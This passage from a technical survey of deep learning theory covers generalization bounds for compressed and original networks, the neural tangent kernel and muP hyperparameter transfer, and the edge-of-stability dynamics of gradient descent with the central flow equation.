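Developers often start from an existing model, and then only the change needs a description. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this idea to a common method of training language models on tasks such as mathematics, in which a program checks the answers and rewards correct ones. They first trained a "teacher" from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, without limiting the size of the description. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher, using a technique that sets the change in the weights with very few adjustable numbers, and rounded those numbers to five levels. A language model's answers are partly random, so they treated each answer as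 a fixed function of the question and random numbers drawn beforehand, which allowed them to apply the theorem for fixed functions.

The student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the student's guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. These bounds are tight for a model of this size, but they apply only to the student, not the teacher, and they take the original model's abilities as given.

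Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, left a language model's weights unchanged and searched only for a prompt that makes it recognize hate speech. Their prior was the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's wording. The short prompt "Is this hate speech?" had an error limit of 46.8 percent and a test error of 11.2 percent. A much longer prompt, which the search had optimized for accuracy alone, did better on the training examples, but its test error was 14.1 percent and its limit, for the same number of examples, was 95.3 percent.

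### Bounds for the original network

Several recent papers try to bound the error of the network people use, without compressing or randomizing it. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report error bounds of 30 to 56 percent for 30 ImageNet classifiers with test errors of 12 to 30 percent. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and count the training images in each. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends on these counts. For a given division, this term is the same for all 30 networks. It is 36.7 percentage points for the simplest division and 26.5 for the best.

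The random-label experiment shows that the theorem, as stated, cannot hold for every network trained on the data. Inception's training error on random ImageNet labels was 4.8 percent. Changing the labels does not change how many images fall into each region, so the formula would limit this network's error on new images to 41.5 percent. But no network can predict random labels from 1,000 classes with less than 99.9 percent error. The mistake is probably in a step of the proof that treats the training examples as independent draws even after the trained network is given, although training fitted the network to those examples.

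Bazinet and colleagues use a sounder method. They train a second network, the surrogate, for which they can prove a tight limit on the error. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. So the original's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement, which they can estimate from extra unlabeled images. The table shows the resulting limits, which hold with about 99 percent probability.

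| Source of the surrogate's guarantee | Limit on MNIST | Limit on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test on images left out of its training | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| *Measured test error of the original network* | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |

All of these limits are far below the 90 percent error of guessing, but the best one in each column comes from what is effectively a test set. Most of the accuracy of the compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 also comes from a first round of training on half of the data, which the theorem does not cover. The part it does cover takes up about 30 bytes and, as Bazinet and colleagues note, improved the network marginally at best.

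*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) also studies the original network, but measures its complexity by the features it has learned. If the inputs to a layer vary in only a few directions, most of that layer's weights have little effect. Each layer therefore adds to the complexity its width times the number of directions its inputs use. In the widest of the paper's MNIST networks, some layers of 4,096 neurons used only 12 to 15 directions. Among networks for CIFAR-10, the total complexity fell from 8.8 million with 20 layers to 2.6 million with 110 layers, while the generalization gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 percentage points. Measures based on the number of weights rise as layers are added. Although the bound follows the right trend, it is still vacuous. It is roughly the square root of complexity divided by the number of examples, and √(2.6 million/50,000) is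 about 7, while the gap can't exceed 1.

### Do these bounds explain generalization?

Wilson, a co-author of several of the compression bounds, thinks that they largely do. He argues that a learner can have any number of functions to choose from, provided that it prefers simple ones among those that fit the data, and that theorists were wrong to assume the number must be small. He illustrates this by fitting a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵ and a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is nearly straight, and the higher terms contribute only when they are needed to fit the data. In his tests, such a curve did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of the same degree, for every amount of data. A similar polynomial of degree 150 fits pure noise exactly, just as the image classifiers did, yet gives reasonable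 curves for structured data.

The countable bound expresses the same idea, since it depends on the description of the chosen function and not on how many others were available. Wilson concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he lists representation learning among the things that remain distinctive about it. He is convincing on the narrower point that the ability to fit random labels does not conflict with good generalization, which a decades-old theorem explains.

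Critics often point out, correctly, that a held-out test set gives a tighter figure for less work, as the 3 percent of Dziugaite and Roy shows. There is little reason, then, to use these bounds merely to measure error. Their value has to come from linking error to a property of the network, and that link can be weaker than it looks. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, use held-out text to bound the error of two trained language models, with a bound that depends on how many features are active inside the model. They concede that a plain test-set bound would be tighter, but argue that it would give no insight into structure. Yet because the text is held out, the guarantee would hold without any mention of features, so it gives no evidence that having few active features makes the models generalize. Bounds computed from the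 training data avoid this problem because their guarantee depends on the network having a short description.

A bound on a copy of a model is more informative about the original when the copy performs nearly as well. Rounding a language model's weights raises its loss by about 0.1, so a guarantee for the rounded version gives some information about the original. When compression ruins the model, as in the document-level bounds, the guarantee applies to a much worse function than the one whose success needs explaining. The same problem arises with Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier.

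The most serious objection is that the theorem gives only half of the explanation, because it does not show why training on real data should produce a compressible network. It starts from a finished network with a short description and derives a low error, without referring to gradient descent, the architecture or the properties of photographs and texts. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument from the loss curve shows that complexity is low without explaining why. The preference for simple solutions that Wilson describes is what is needed, but someone would have to derive it from the training procedure before we could predict which networks will have it.

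These theorems also assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. Zhu and colleagues note that their guarantee no longer holds when the tasks change, unless someone supplies labeled examples of the new tasks. A model with a proven accuracy on one collection of mathematics problems could do badly on another without contradicting the bound.

Dziugaite and Roy write that "in order to explain generalization, we need nonvacuous bounds". This is true of explanations that rest on an upper limit on error. If someone uses such a limit to argue that a network generalizes because its weights are small or its description is short, the limit has to be low enough to support the conclusion. But a theory could also calculate the typical error accurately without proving any limit, so not every explanation needs a non-vacuous bound. Having such a bound is also not enough to explain generalization,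 because a test set provides one for any network. The compression and PAC-Bayes bounds provide guarantees, mostly for compressed or randomized copies of the network. They don't predict error in advance, since one computes them after training, and they give no mechanistic account, although a proof that starts from a known mechanism might provide both an account and a guarantee.

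## The neural tangent kernel: a rigorous theory of networks that do not learn features

Compression bounds apply to a finished network and don't explain how training produces it. In 2018 theorists found a limiting case in which they could follow training exactly from start to finish. When a network's layers are extremely wide and its random initial weights have the usual size, training amounts to a kernel method, an older and much simpler way of learning. This allowed theorists to prove results about deep networks that they couldn't prove before. But networks in this limit don't learn features, meaning that the way their inner layers represent inputs doesn't change during training.

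### Learning by similarity

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. To make a prediction for a new input, a kernel method compares it with every training input and takes a weighted sum of the similarities:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

Kernel regression chooses the coefficients a₁ to aₙ so that f gives the right answer for all n training examples, which only requires solving n linear equations. The method's inductive bias comes from the kernel, which does not change during learning.

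The café network with a single receipt is an example. Its kernel is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two orders and adds the results. The receipt is for one coffee and one cake, totalling 6 dollars. Its similarity to itself is 1 + 1 = 2, so its coefficient must be 3. An order of three coffees and one cake has a similarity of 3 + 1 = 4 to the receipt, so the predicted bill is 3 × 4 = 12 dollars, the same answer that gradient descent from zero weights gave.

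The reason for this agreement carries over to deep networks. Let g(x) be the gradient of a network's output with respect to its weights, computed at the initial weights θ₀. It lists how strongly the output for x responds to each weight. While the weights stay close to their initial values, the first-order expansion of the network is accurate:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, although it can still be a complicated function of x. Now train on one example x′ with label y and the loss ½(f(x′) − y)². A gradient step changes the weights by −η(f(x′) − y) g(x′), and this changes the output for any other input x by

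−η × (f(x′) − y) × g(x)·g(x′)

The product g(x)·g(x′) therefore determines how much learning about x′ affects the prediction for x. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this product the neural tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar under the kernel if their outputs depend on the weights in similar ways. For the café network, the gradient is the input, so the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs.

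In most networks the gradients change as the weights move, and the kernel changes with them. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinitely wide layers, the kernel stays constant throughout training. It depends only on the depth of the network, the neurons' nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, not on the particular random weights.

### What follows from a constant kernel

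Let u be the list of the network's outputs on the training examples, y the list of labels, and H the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. With very small steps and the squared error, training follows the equation

du/dt = −H(u − y)

We can split the errors u − y into patterns, the eigenvectors of H, that shrink independently of one another. A pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). After a training time of 5, a pattern with λ = 1 has lost more than 99 percent of its size, while one with λ = 0.01 has lost 5 percent.

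If all the eigenvalues are positive, gradient descent cannot get stuck and the training error must go to zero, even though the loss is a complicated function of the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues are positive for distinct inputs of equal length if the network has a hidden layer and its nonlinearity is not a polynomial. The network fits some patterns more slowly than others, and the slow ones may be mostly noise, which is a reason to stop training early.

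In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) extended the result to networks of finite width. They proved that if every layer of a fully connected network is wide enough, the fully trained network's prediction on a new input is very probably within ε of the kernel regression prediction. The earlier proof took the layer widths to infinity one after another and covered only a limited training time. The required width is polynomial in the number of examples, 1/ε and other quantities, but the theorem does not specify the polynomial, so an engineer cannot use it to check whether 1,000 neurons per layer are enough.

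The test error of such a network can also be calculated. Simon and colleagues describe formulas that predict the average test error of kernel regression from the structure of the inputs and the function to be learned. The predictions agree closely with experiments and reproduce double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as a model grows. The formulas give the typical error rather than an upper bound, but they apply to real networks only to the extent that the kernel stays constant.

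### Two ways to scale a two-layer network

Whether the kernel stays constant depends on a choice of scale that is easy to overlook. Take a network with N hidden neurons,

f(x) = s × [ a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nφ(w_N·x) ]

where wᵢ are the input weights of neuron i, aᵢ is its output weight, φ is the nonlinearity and s is a fixed number. All weights start at random values with a typical size of 1 and random signs.

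Suppose first that s = 1/√N. A sum of N terms with random signs has a typical size of √N, so the initial output is about 1 at any width. With 10,000 neurons, moving one weight changes the output by about 1/100 of the movement. If training needs to change the output by 1, each weight only needs to move by about 1/100, because all the neurons can push the output in the same direction and 10,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1. With a million neurons, a movement of 1/1,000 is enough. Each neuron therefore responds to its inputs almost exactly as it did before training. The input weights still contribute to learning because, as Jacot and colleagues point out, the change in each neuron shrinks with width but the combined effect does not.

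With s = 1/N, moving a weight changes the output by only 1/10,000 of the movement. To change the output by 1, all 10,000 weights must each move by about 1, since 10,000 × 1 × 1/10,000 = 1. This holds at any width if the learning rate grows in proportion to N to make up for the smaller gradients. The weights now move as far as their initial size, and the neurons come to respond to different features.

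Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called training lazy if a model and its first-order expansion follow nearly the same path until training stops. The alternative is the feature-learning or "rich" regime, in which the inner representations change substantially. Chizat and colleagues showed that great width is only one route to laziness. If we multiply the output of almost any smooth model by a large number α, and arrange for the output to start at zero, the weights have to move only about 1/α to fit the data. Over such a short distance the gradients hardly change. For the squared error, training is lazy when

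(initial distance from the target) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

is much smaller than 1, with both derivatives taken with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by α multiplies each derivative by α, so the ratio falls as 1/α.

To compare the regimes, Chizat and colleagues generated data in 100 dimensions with a network of three hidden neurons and trained wider networks to imitate it. As they added neurons, the test error rose with 1/√N scaling but stayed close to zero with 1/N scaling.

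### Kernels against trained networks

Arora and colleagues found a way to compute the exact neural tangent kernel of a convolutional network, which let them measure how well an infinitely wide network would classify CIFAR-10. The table compares the kernel's test accuracies with those of ordinary trained networks with 1,024 channels per layer. "Pooling" means the network averages each feature over the whole image before the last layer.

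| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reached 77.43 percent accuracy, 10 points higher than earlier methods with fixed kernels. Kernels also did better than the shallowest networks. Without pooling, however, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the networks' accuracy by almost 16 points but did not improve the kernels'. With pooling and at least four layers, the networks were 5 to 7 points ahead. Arora and colleagues also turned off data augmentation and other common aids to make the comparison fair, so the networks in the table are weaker than the ones people used in practice.

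Chizat and colleagues made two standard designs, VGG-11 and ResNet, lazy by multiplying their outputs by 10 million. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.7 to 61.7 percent for VGG-11 and from 91.0 to 56.7 percent for ResNet. Part of this loss came from underfitting rather than missing features. The lazy networks reached only 61.0 and 55.0 percent on their own training images, because some patterns have such small eigenvalues that training hardly fits them. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by solving the kernel equations exactly, so their smaller gap is a better measure of the accuracy lost by keeping features fixed.

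Theorists have also proved that a kernel can need far more data than a network. Simon and colleagues summarize results for cases where the inputs are normally distributed and the target depends on only a few directions in the input space. Networks need fewer examples in these cases because their neurons' weights can align with those directions.

A rough count shows why a kernel is at a disadvantage. The neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, and after n examples its prediction is a combination of just n functions, one for each training input. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, and the target is a cubic function of the position along one unknown direction. There are about 172,000 independent, purely cubic functions on this sphere, so with 10,000 examples the kernel can capture at most about 6 percent of the purely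 cubic part of the target, on average over all directions. Only 100 numbers are needed to specify the direction, and a network that finds it only has to learn a function of one variable. Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so this kind of proof shows that the gap can be large, but not how large it is for real data.

The first-order expansion still works in some settings. It is accurate at the beginning of any training run, and Jacot and colleagues found that wide networks trained on MNIST behaved much like the infinite-width limit. Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model a little further for a particular task, may be a more important case. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that it happens in a nearly linear regime. This may be because the model already has useful features, so its weights don't need to move far. The kernel then comes from the pretrained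 weights instead of random ones, and the theory takes the learned features as given.

### Limits in which features change

In about 2018, several groups, including Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, and Chizat and Bach, worked out what happens at infinite width with 1/N scaling. The output is then an average over neurons, so the distribution of the neurons' weights describes the whole network. A differential equation governs how this distribution changes during training. This is called the mean-field limit, after a method in physics that replaces the many forces on a particle with an average one. Chizat and Bach proved that training in this limit finds the lowest possible loss if the neurons start out diverse enough. For some years, the theory covered only networks with two layers.

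Tensor Programs, a series of papers by Greg Yang and co-authors, extended it to deeper networks. Yang wrote each learning rate and initial variance as a constant times a power of the width, then asked which powers let a network keep learning at infinite width without its outputs blowing up. According to Simon and colleagues, every such set of powers either keeps the features frozen, as in the neural tangent kernel, or lets them evolve. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is the set of powers that makes every layer learn features as fast as it can without becoming unstable.

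Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain the idea with a network that has one input, n hidden neurons without a nonlinearity and one output:

f(x) = (V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ) × x

By the usual rules, each U starts at a size of about 1 and each V at about 1/√n. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to each V and θV to each U, where θ depends on the error and the input. The new sum contains the term θ(U₁² + … + Uₙ²), which is about θn. Going from 256 to 8,192 neurons makes this term 32 times as large. Dividing the learning rate by n would stop the term from growing with width, but each U would then change by only about θ/n^1.5, and the input layer of a wide network would practically stop learning.

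With μP, each V starts at about 1/n instead, and the learning rate is 1/n for V and n for U. Then the terms θ(U₁² + … + Uₙ²)/n and nθ(V₁² + … + Vₙ²) are both about θ. Each U changes by nθ × 1/n = θ. Both layers learn, and none of these amounts depends on the width.

The rules for language models follow from similar arithmetic. Developers usually train these models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up n inputs. If n weights each move by η in the direction that fits the current input, the sum changes by about nη, so the learning rate has to fall as 1/n. The embedding layer, which stores a list of numbers for each token, looks up one list at a time without adding anything up, so its learning rate should stay the same. When the width grows from 256 to 4,096, μP divides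 the hidden layers' learning rate by 16 and keeps the embedding layer's unchanged.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

If these rules make the size of each layer's changes independent of width, the best settings for a narrow network may also be the best for a wide one. Developers can then search for a good learning rate on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and rescale it by the rules for a wide one. Yang and colleagues first checked this with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. Between widths of 256 and 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten under the usual rules but stayed the same under μP.

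They then tuned BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, by trying 256 combinations of settings only on a model with 13 million weights. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With the best combination, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. When they copied settings from the small model without μP, training diverged.

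The largest test was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. Yang and colleagues searched for settings on a model 168 times smaller, with 40 million weights, using 7 percent as much compute as the full training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. They report two flaws in this comparison. The rerun used a different form of attention by mistake, and the new model used more precise arithmetic because training had kept diverging. So we can't attribute the whole improvement to the learning rate and other transferred settings.

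A smaller experiment on translation gives cleaner evidence. Yang and colleagues repeated the whole hyperparameter search 25 times with the same computing budget, either on the full model or on one a quarter as wide. The median score was 35.33 when they transferred settings from the small model and 35.00 when they tuned the full model directly. Bad outcomes were also much rarer with transfer, because the budget allowed 64 trials on the small model but only 5 on the full one.

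The method does not work well for settings that control overfitting, such as dropout, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Transfer between networks of different depths worked only for some designs. Developers still adopted the method widely. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, list Cerebras-GPT, Falcon-H1 and Command A among the language models trained with variants of μP, and note that configuration files suggest the same for Grok-2.

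### Why the transfer works

Yang and colleagues pointed out that the success of transfer is puzzling. The best learning rate must have already converged at the small model's width, while the loss must not have, or there would be no reason to train the large model. The theory of infinite width does not explain why the learning rate converges at a much smaller width than the loss.

Hayou (2025) took a first step in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* by proving that, in deep networks without nonlinearities, the best learning rate approaches a fixed positive number as the width grows. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) showed in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* that this is not enough to make transfer worthwhile. Near the optimum, the loss is roughly a parabola, so the extra loss from a wrong learning rate grows with the square of the error in the rate. If the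 error falls as 1/√n, where n is the width of the small model, the extra loss falls as 1/n. Transfer then has no long-run advantage over tuning the final model directly when the loss itself also approaches its limit as 1/n. If the error falls as 1/n, the extra loss falls as 1/n², and transfer is clearly better.

Which case applies depends on the data. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer networks with μP on an artificial task and found that the best learning rate jumped at a width of 8,192. A rate tuned on narrower networks would have been a bad choice at that width. μP alone therefore does not guarantee useful transfer.

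To explain why the best learning rate usually carries over between language models of different widths, Ghosh and colleagues smoothed the path of the weights to remove oscillations, much as the theory of central flows does for gradient descent. They then separated the few directions in each training step that reduce the loss most from the rest. In Llama-style models, these leading directions accounted for most of the fall in loss, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider models, especially late in training. Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that the leading directions determine the best learning rate, while the others make wider models perform better. With Muon, a newer optimizer, the fall in loss was spread over many more directions, so the explanation may not hold for every training method.

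Dividing the learning rate by the width n, as μP does, makes sense if the updates to a layer line up with its inputs while its random initial weights do not. Kosson and colleagues tested this assumption in LLaMA models. At first the updates did line up better than the weights, and the difference was larger in wider layers, but it soon disappeared. From then on, μP made the updates in wide models too small.

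Transfer still worked because of weight decay. After a while, its pull on the weights towards zero balances the updates. The size of an update relative to the weights then depends only on the product of the learning rate and the decay strength. For a model 16 times as wide, μP divides the learning rate by 16. If developers also multiply the decay strength by 16, the product stays the same, which cancels μP's correction later in training. When Kosson and colleagues left the decay strength unchanged, the learning rate transferred poorly. They conclude that μP mainly provides a gentle start. A slow exponential warmup of the learning rate gave much of the same benefit without μP, although it needed tuning and was less stable at high rates.

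In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) compared μP with a standard setup that divides every learning rate by the width, using language models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. They identified four differences between the two setups and tested all 16 combinations. Nearly all of μP's benefit came from its higher learning rate for the embedding layer. When they raised only that rate in the standard setup to its μP level, training became stable and hyperparameters transferred about as well as in μP. When they lowered it in μP, the instabilities came back.

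This partly supports the original reasoning, because Yang and colleagues had already warned that a single learning rate small enough for the other layers would keep a wide model from learning its embeddings. All 16 combinations scaled the hidden layers the same way, so the result doesn't show that this scaling is unimportant. But Kalra and Barkeshli think the existing theory doesn't adequately explain the transfer. μP assumes a fixed number of training steps and a fixed dataset as width goes to infinity, whereas developers of language models take many more steps than a layer has neurons and add data as models grow.

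### Finite width as a correction

Roberts and Yaida, working with Boris Hanin, repaired the kernel theory differently. They kept the usual scaling and treated the finite width of real networks as a small correction to the infinite-width limit, as physicists do when they add weak interactions to a solvable model. The size of the correction depends on the ratio of depth to width, which is 0.01 for ten layers of 1,000 neurons. In the corrected theory, the kernel varies from one random initialization to the next and changes during training, so the network learns features.

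In this approach, feature learning is an effect of finite width that fades as networks get wider, whereas with μP it persists at any width. One experiment by Yang and colleagues supports μP as a description of large models. They trained four-layer transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768 on GPT-3's data with the same settings, and the wider models matched or beat the narrower ones almost throughout training. If useful features came mainly from finite width, we would expect the benefit of extra width to run out. However, badly chosen learning rates would also have made it run out, so the experiment is better evidence about which scaling to use than about which theory is correct.

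### Rigor and realism

The theorems about the neural tangent kernel are among the most complete in the field, since they cover the whole of training and the resulting predictions. They are possible because the features do not change. Theorists had chosen a scaling that keeps signals at a reasonable size before training begins, and they learned only through a proof that it also freezes the features. Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training was unlikely to explain the success of neural networks, and the accuracy figures support this conclusion.

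The main argument for the exact theory is that its limit has no feature learning, so it provides a baseline for measuring what feature learning adds, such as the 5 to 7 points on CIFAR-10. Simon and colleagues present the feature-learning limits as an answer to the kernel limit's shortcomings, but the mean-field papers appeared at about the same time as the neural tangent kernel. A 2026 essay, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, traces Yang's methods to another line of work, on how signals pass through random networks before training. The neural tangent kernel was therefore one of several sources of μP. The essay credits this tradition with cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice, although its author remains doubtful about a complete theory of deep learning.

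A sceptic can reply that μP never needed the heavy mathematics. The example with U and V takes a few lines of algebra, and the essay acknowledges that a toy model is enough to rederive μP. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 strengthen this objection, because μP works in conditions where its formal assumptions fail. Yang and colleagues argued that μP is the only parameterization that allows transfer across widths, yet Kosson and colleagues got good transfer with a version that leaves out μP's special rules for attention and the output layer.

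Still, a short derivation is easier to find once the answer is known. Engineers had long guessed the settings for large models from small ones, with mixed results, even though the algebra they needed was available. Infinite-width theory led researchers to ask how much each layer changes as the width grows, and that question proved more useful than the theorems. Rigor therefore helped here by directing attention to the right quantity, since the proofs do not cover the models that benefit.

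The neural tangent kernel is a successful effective theory of lazy networks. It guarantees that training will fit the data and accurately predicts test error, but it does not describe most networks in use. μP predicts the best learning rate and a few other hyperparameters in advance, but not the error a model will reach. Neither gives a mechanistic account of what a network has learned.

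## Gradient descent at the edge of stability: predicting the path of training

Theorists can follow the training of extremely wide networks because the kernel stays constant, and the curvature of the loss then barely changes either. In ordinary networks the curvature changes a great deal, but in 2021 researchers found that it rises to a level that depends on the learning rate and stays there. This observation led to an equation, the central flow, that closely predicts the path of the weights in small networks without assuming that their features stay fixed.

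### When a step is too long

Take a loss with a single weight, L(x) = ½Sx², where S is the curvature. The gradient is Sx, so a step of gradient descent gives

new x = (1 − ηS) × x

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses a curvature of 20 as an example. With a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the weight by −0.8. Starting from 1, the weight goes to −0.8, 0.64 and −0.51, and approaches the minimum at zero. With a learning rate of 0.11, each step multiplies the weight by −1.2, so it goes to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, and after 20 steps it is at about 38. The boundary between converging and diverging is a factor of −1, which occurs when the curvature (S) equals 2 divided by the learning rate (η), or S = 2/η.

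With many weights, the second derivatives of the loss form a table called the Hessian matrix. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space. On a quadratic loss, the position along each eigenvector changes like the single weight above, with the eigenvalue as the curvature. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, so gradient descent on a quadratic diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The café network with one receipt has a sharpness of 4, which is why every learning rate below 2/4 = 0.5 worked.

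The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, but researchers can usually find its sharpest direction without writing them all out. They pick a random direction, move the weights slightly along it and record how the gradient changes. That change is proportional to the Hessian multiplied by the direction. They then use the result as the next direction, and after enough repetitions it usually lines up with the sharpest one.

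### What happens in real networks

Textbook proofs that gradient descent works usually assume that the sharpness stays below some limit ℓ, and that η is less than 2/ℓ. The descent lemma then guarantees that

new loss ≤ old loss − η(1 − ηℓ/2) × (length of the gradient)²

so every step lowers the loss.

Cohen and colleagues tested this with full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient from the entire training set at every step. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons each and was trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold 2/η is 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as they would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later the loss jumped. But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss often rose from one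 step to the next but kept falling over long stretches. They named this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 for a network at the edge, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near 300.

This contradicts both the assumption that sharpness stays below 2/η and the conclusion that the loss falls at every step. Smaller steps would restore the textbook conditions but make training much slower. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 in near-infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below 2/η throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the threshold is only 12.5, training took 329 steps.

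The same pattern appeared in eleven small designs and in a transformer trained on text. But in shallow or very wide networks, and on easy data, the sharpness may rise only a little. With cross-entropy, the −ln p loss used to train language models, the sharpness often drops again near the end of training.

### How oscillation reduces sharpness

Cohen and colleagues did not know what keeps training from diverging. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains this with the third derivatives of the loss, which describe how its curvature changes as the parameters change.

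A loss with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, mentions this one:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − cy

It describes a valley whose floor runs along x = 0. The curvature across the valley is y, so the valley narrows as y grows, and the small number c tilts the floor down towards the narrow end. A step of gradient descent gives

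new x = (1 − ηy) × x
new y = y + η(c − ½x²)

Let η = 0.1 and c = 0.5, so that the threshold is 20, and suppose x is still small when y gets there. Training then goes through a cycle:

1. While x is small, the tilt raises the sharpness y by 0.05 per step, and it passes 20.
2. At a sharpness of 21, each step reverses the sign of x and makes it 10 percent larger.
3. Once x is larger than 1 in either direction, the term ½x² outweighs the tilt and the sharpness falls. At x = 2 it falls by 0.15 per step.
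4. At a sharpness of 19, each step makes x 10 percent smaller. When x is small enough, the sharpness starts rising again.

The sharpness falls in the third stage because the valley walls are lower where the valley is wider, so from anywhere on a wall, downhill is partly towards the wide end. This is true of both walls, because x² is the same on either side.

The same thing happens in a network. Let w be a point on the valley floor, u the sharpest direction, S the sharpness and ∇S the direction in which sharpness increases fastest. At a distance x from the floor, the gradient is

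∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The middle term causes the oscillation. The last one comes from the third derivatives, so any quadratic approximation omits it. Because gradient descent moves against the gradient, this term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and the push grows with the square of the oscillation. Damian and colleagues call this self-stabilization. The resulting equations are predator-prey equations in another form, in which high sharpness makes the oscillation grow and a large oscillation reduces the sharpness.

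In the two-weight valley the loss stops falling once the sharpness is stuck at 20, but a real network has millions of other directions in which the loss can keep falling. Damian and colleagues proved that, for a limited number of steps, gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The proof assumes that only one direction is unstable and that the sharpness would otherwise keep rising. Their equations matched the measured loss and sharpness of three small networks. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rigorously analyzes a simple constructed function, including why its final sharpness ends up near 2/η.

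### Deriving the central flow

In most networks, several directions become unstable, and their oscillations interact in complex and often chaotic ways. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) therefore models the average path of the weights rather than each oscillation.

For one unstable direction the derivation takes a few lines. Write the weights as a smooth average path w plus an oscillation xu, and average the gradient formula above over many steps. The swings to either side cancel, so the average of x is zero and the middle term disappears. The average of x², which we call σ², is not zero. In continuous time, the average path then follows

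dw/dt = −η [ ∇L + ½σ²∇S ]

This is ordinary gradient descent with an extra pull towards lower sharpness. To find σ², compute how fast the sharpness changes along this path:

dS/dt = η [ −∇L·∇S − ½σ²‖∇S‖² ]

The first term is the rise in sharpness that training would cause without oscillation. In experiments the sharpness stays at 2/η, so dS/dt has to be zero, and only one value of σ² achieves this:

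σ² = 2(−∇L·∇S) / ‖∇S‖²

In the two-weight valley, −∇L·∇S is 0.5 and ‖∇S‖² is 1, so σ² is 1 and an oscillation of size 1 exactly balances the tilt.

Substituting σ² into the equation for the path removes the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness, so the weights move along the boundary of the region where sharpness is at most 2/η. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient descent with infinitely small steps. When there are several unstable directions, a covariance matrix replaces σ², and similar conditions determine it uniquely.

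The loss along the central flow never rises, so the jumps in a real loss curve come from the oscillation, which adds σ²/η to the average loss. The learning rate determines both how fast training proceeds and how sharp a region the weights can enter.

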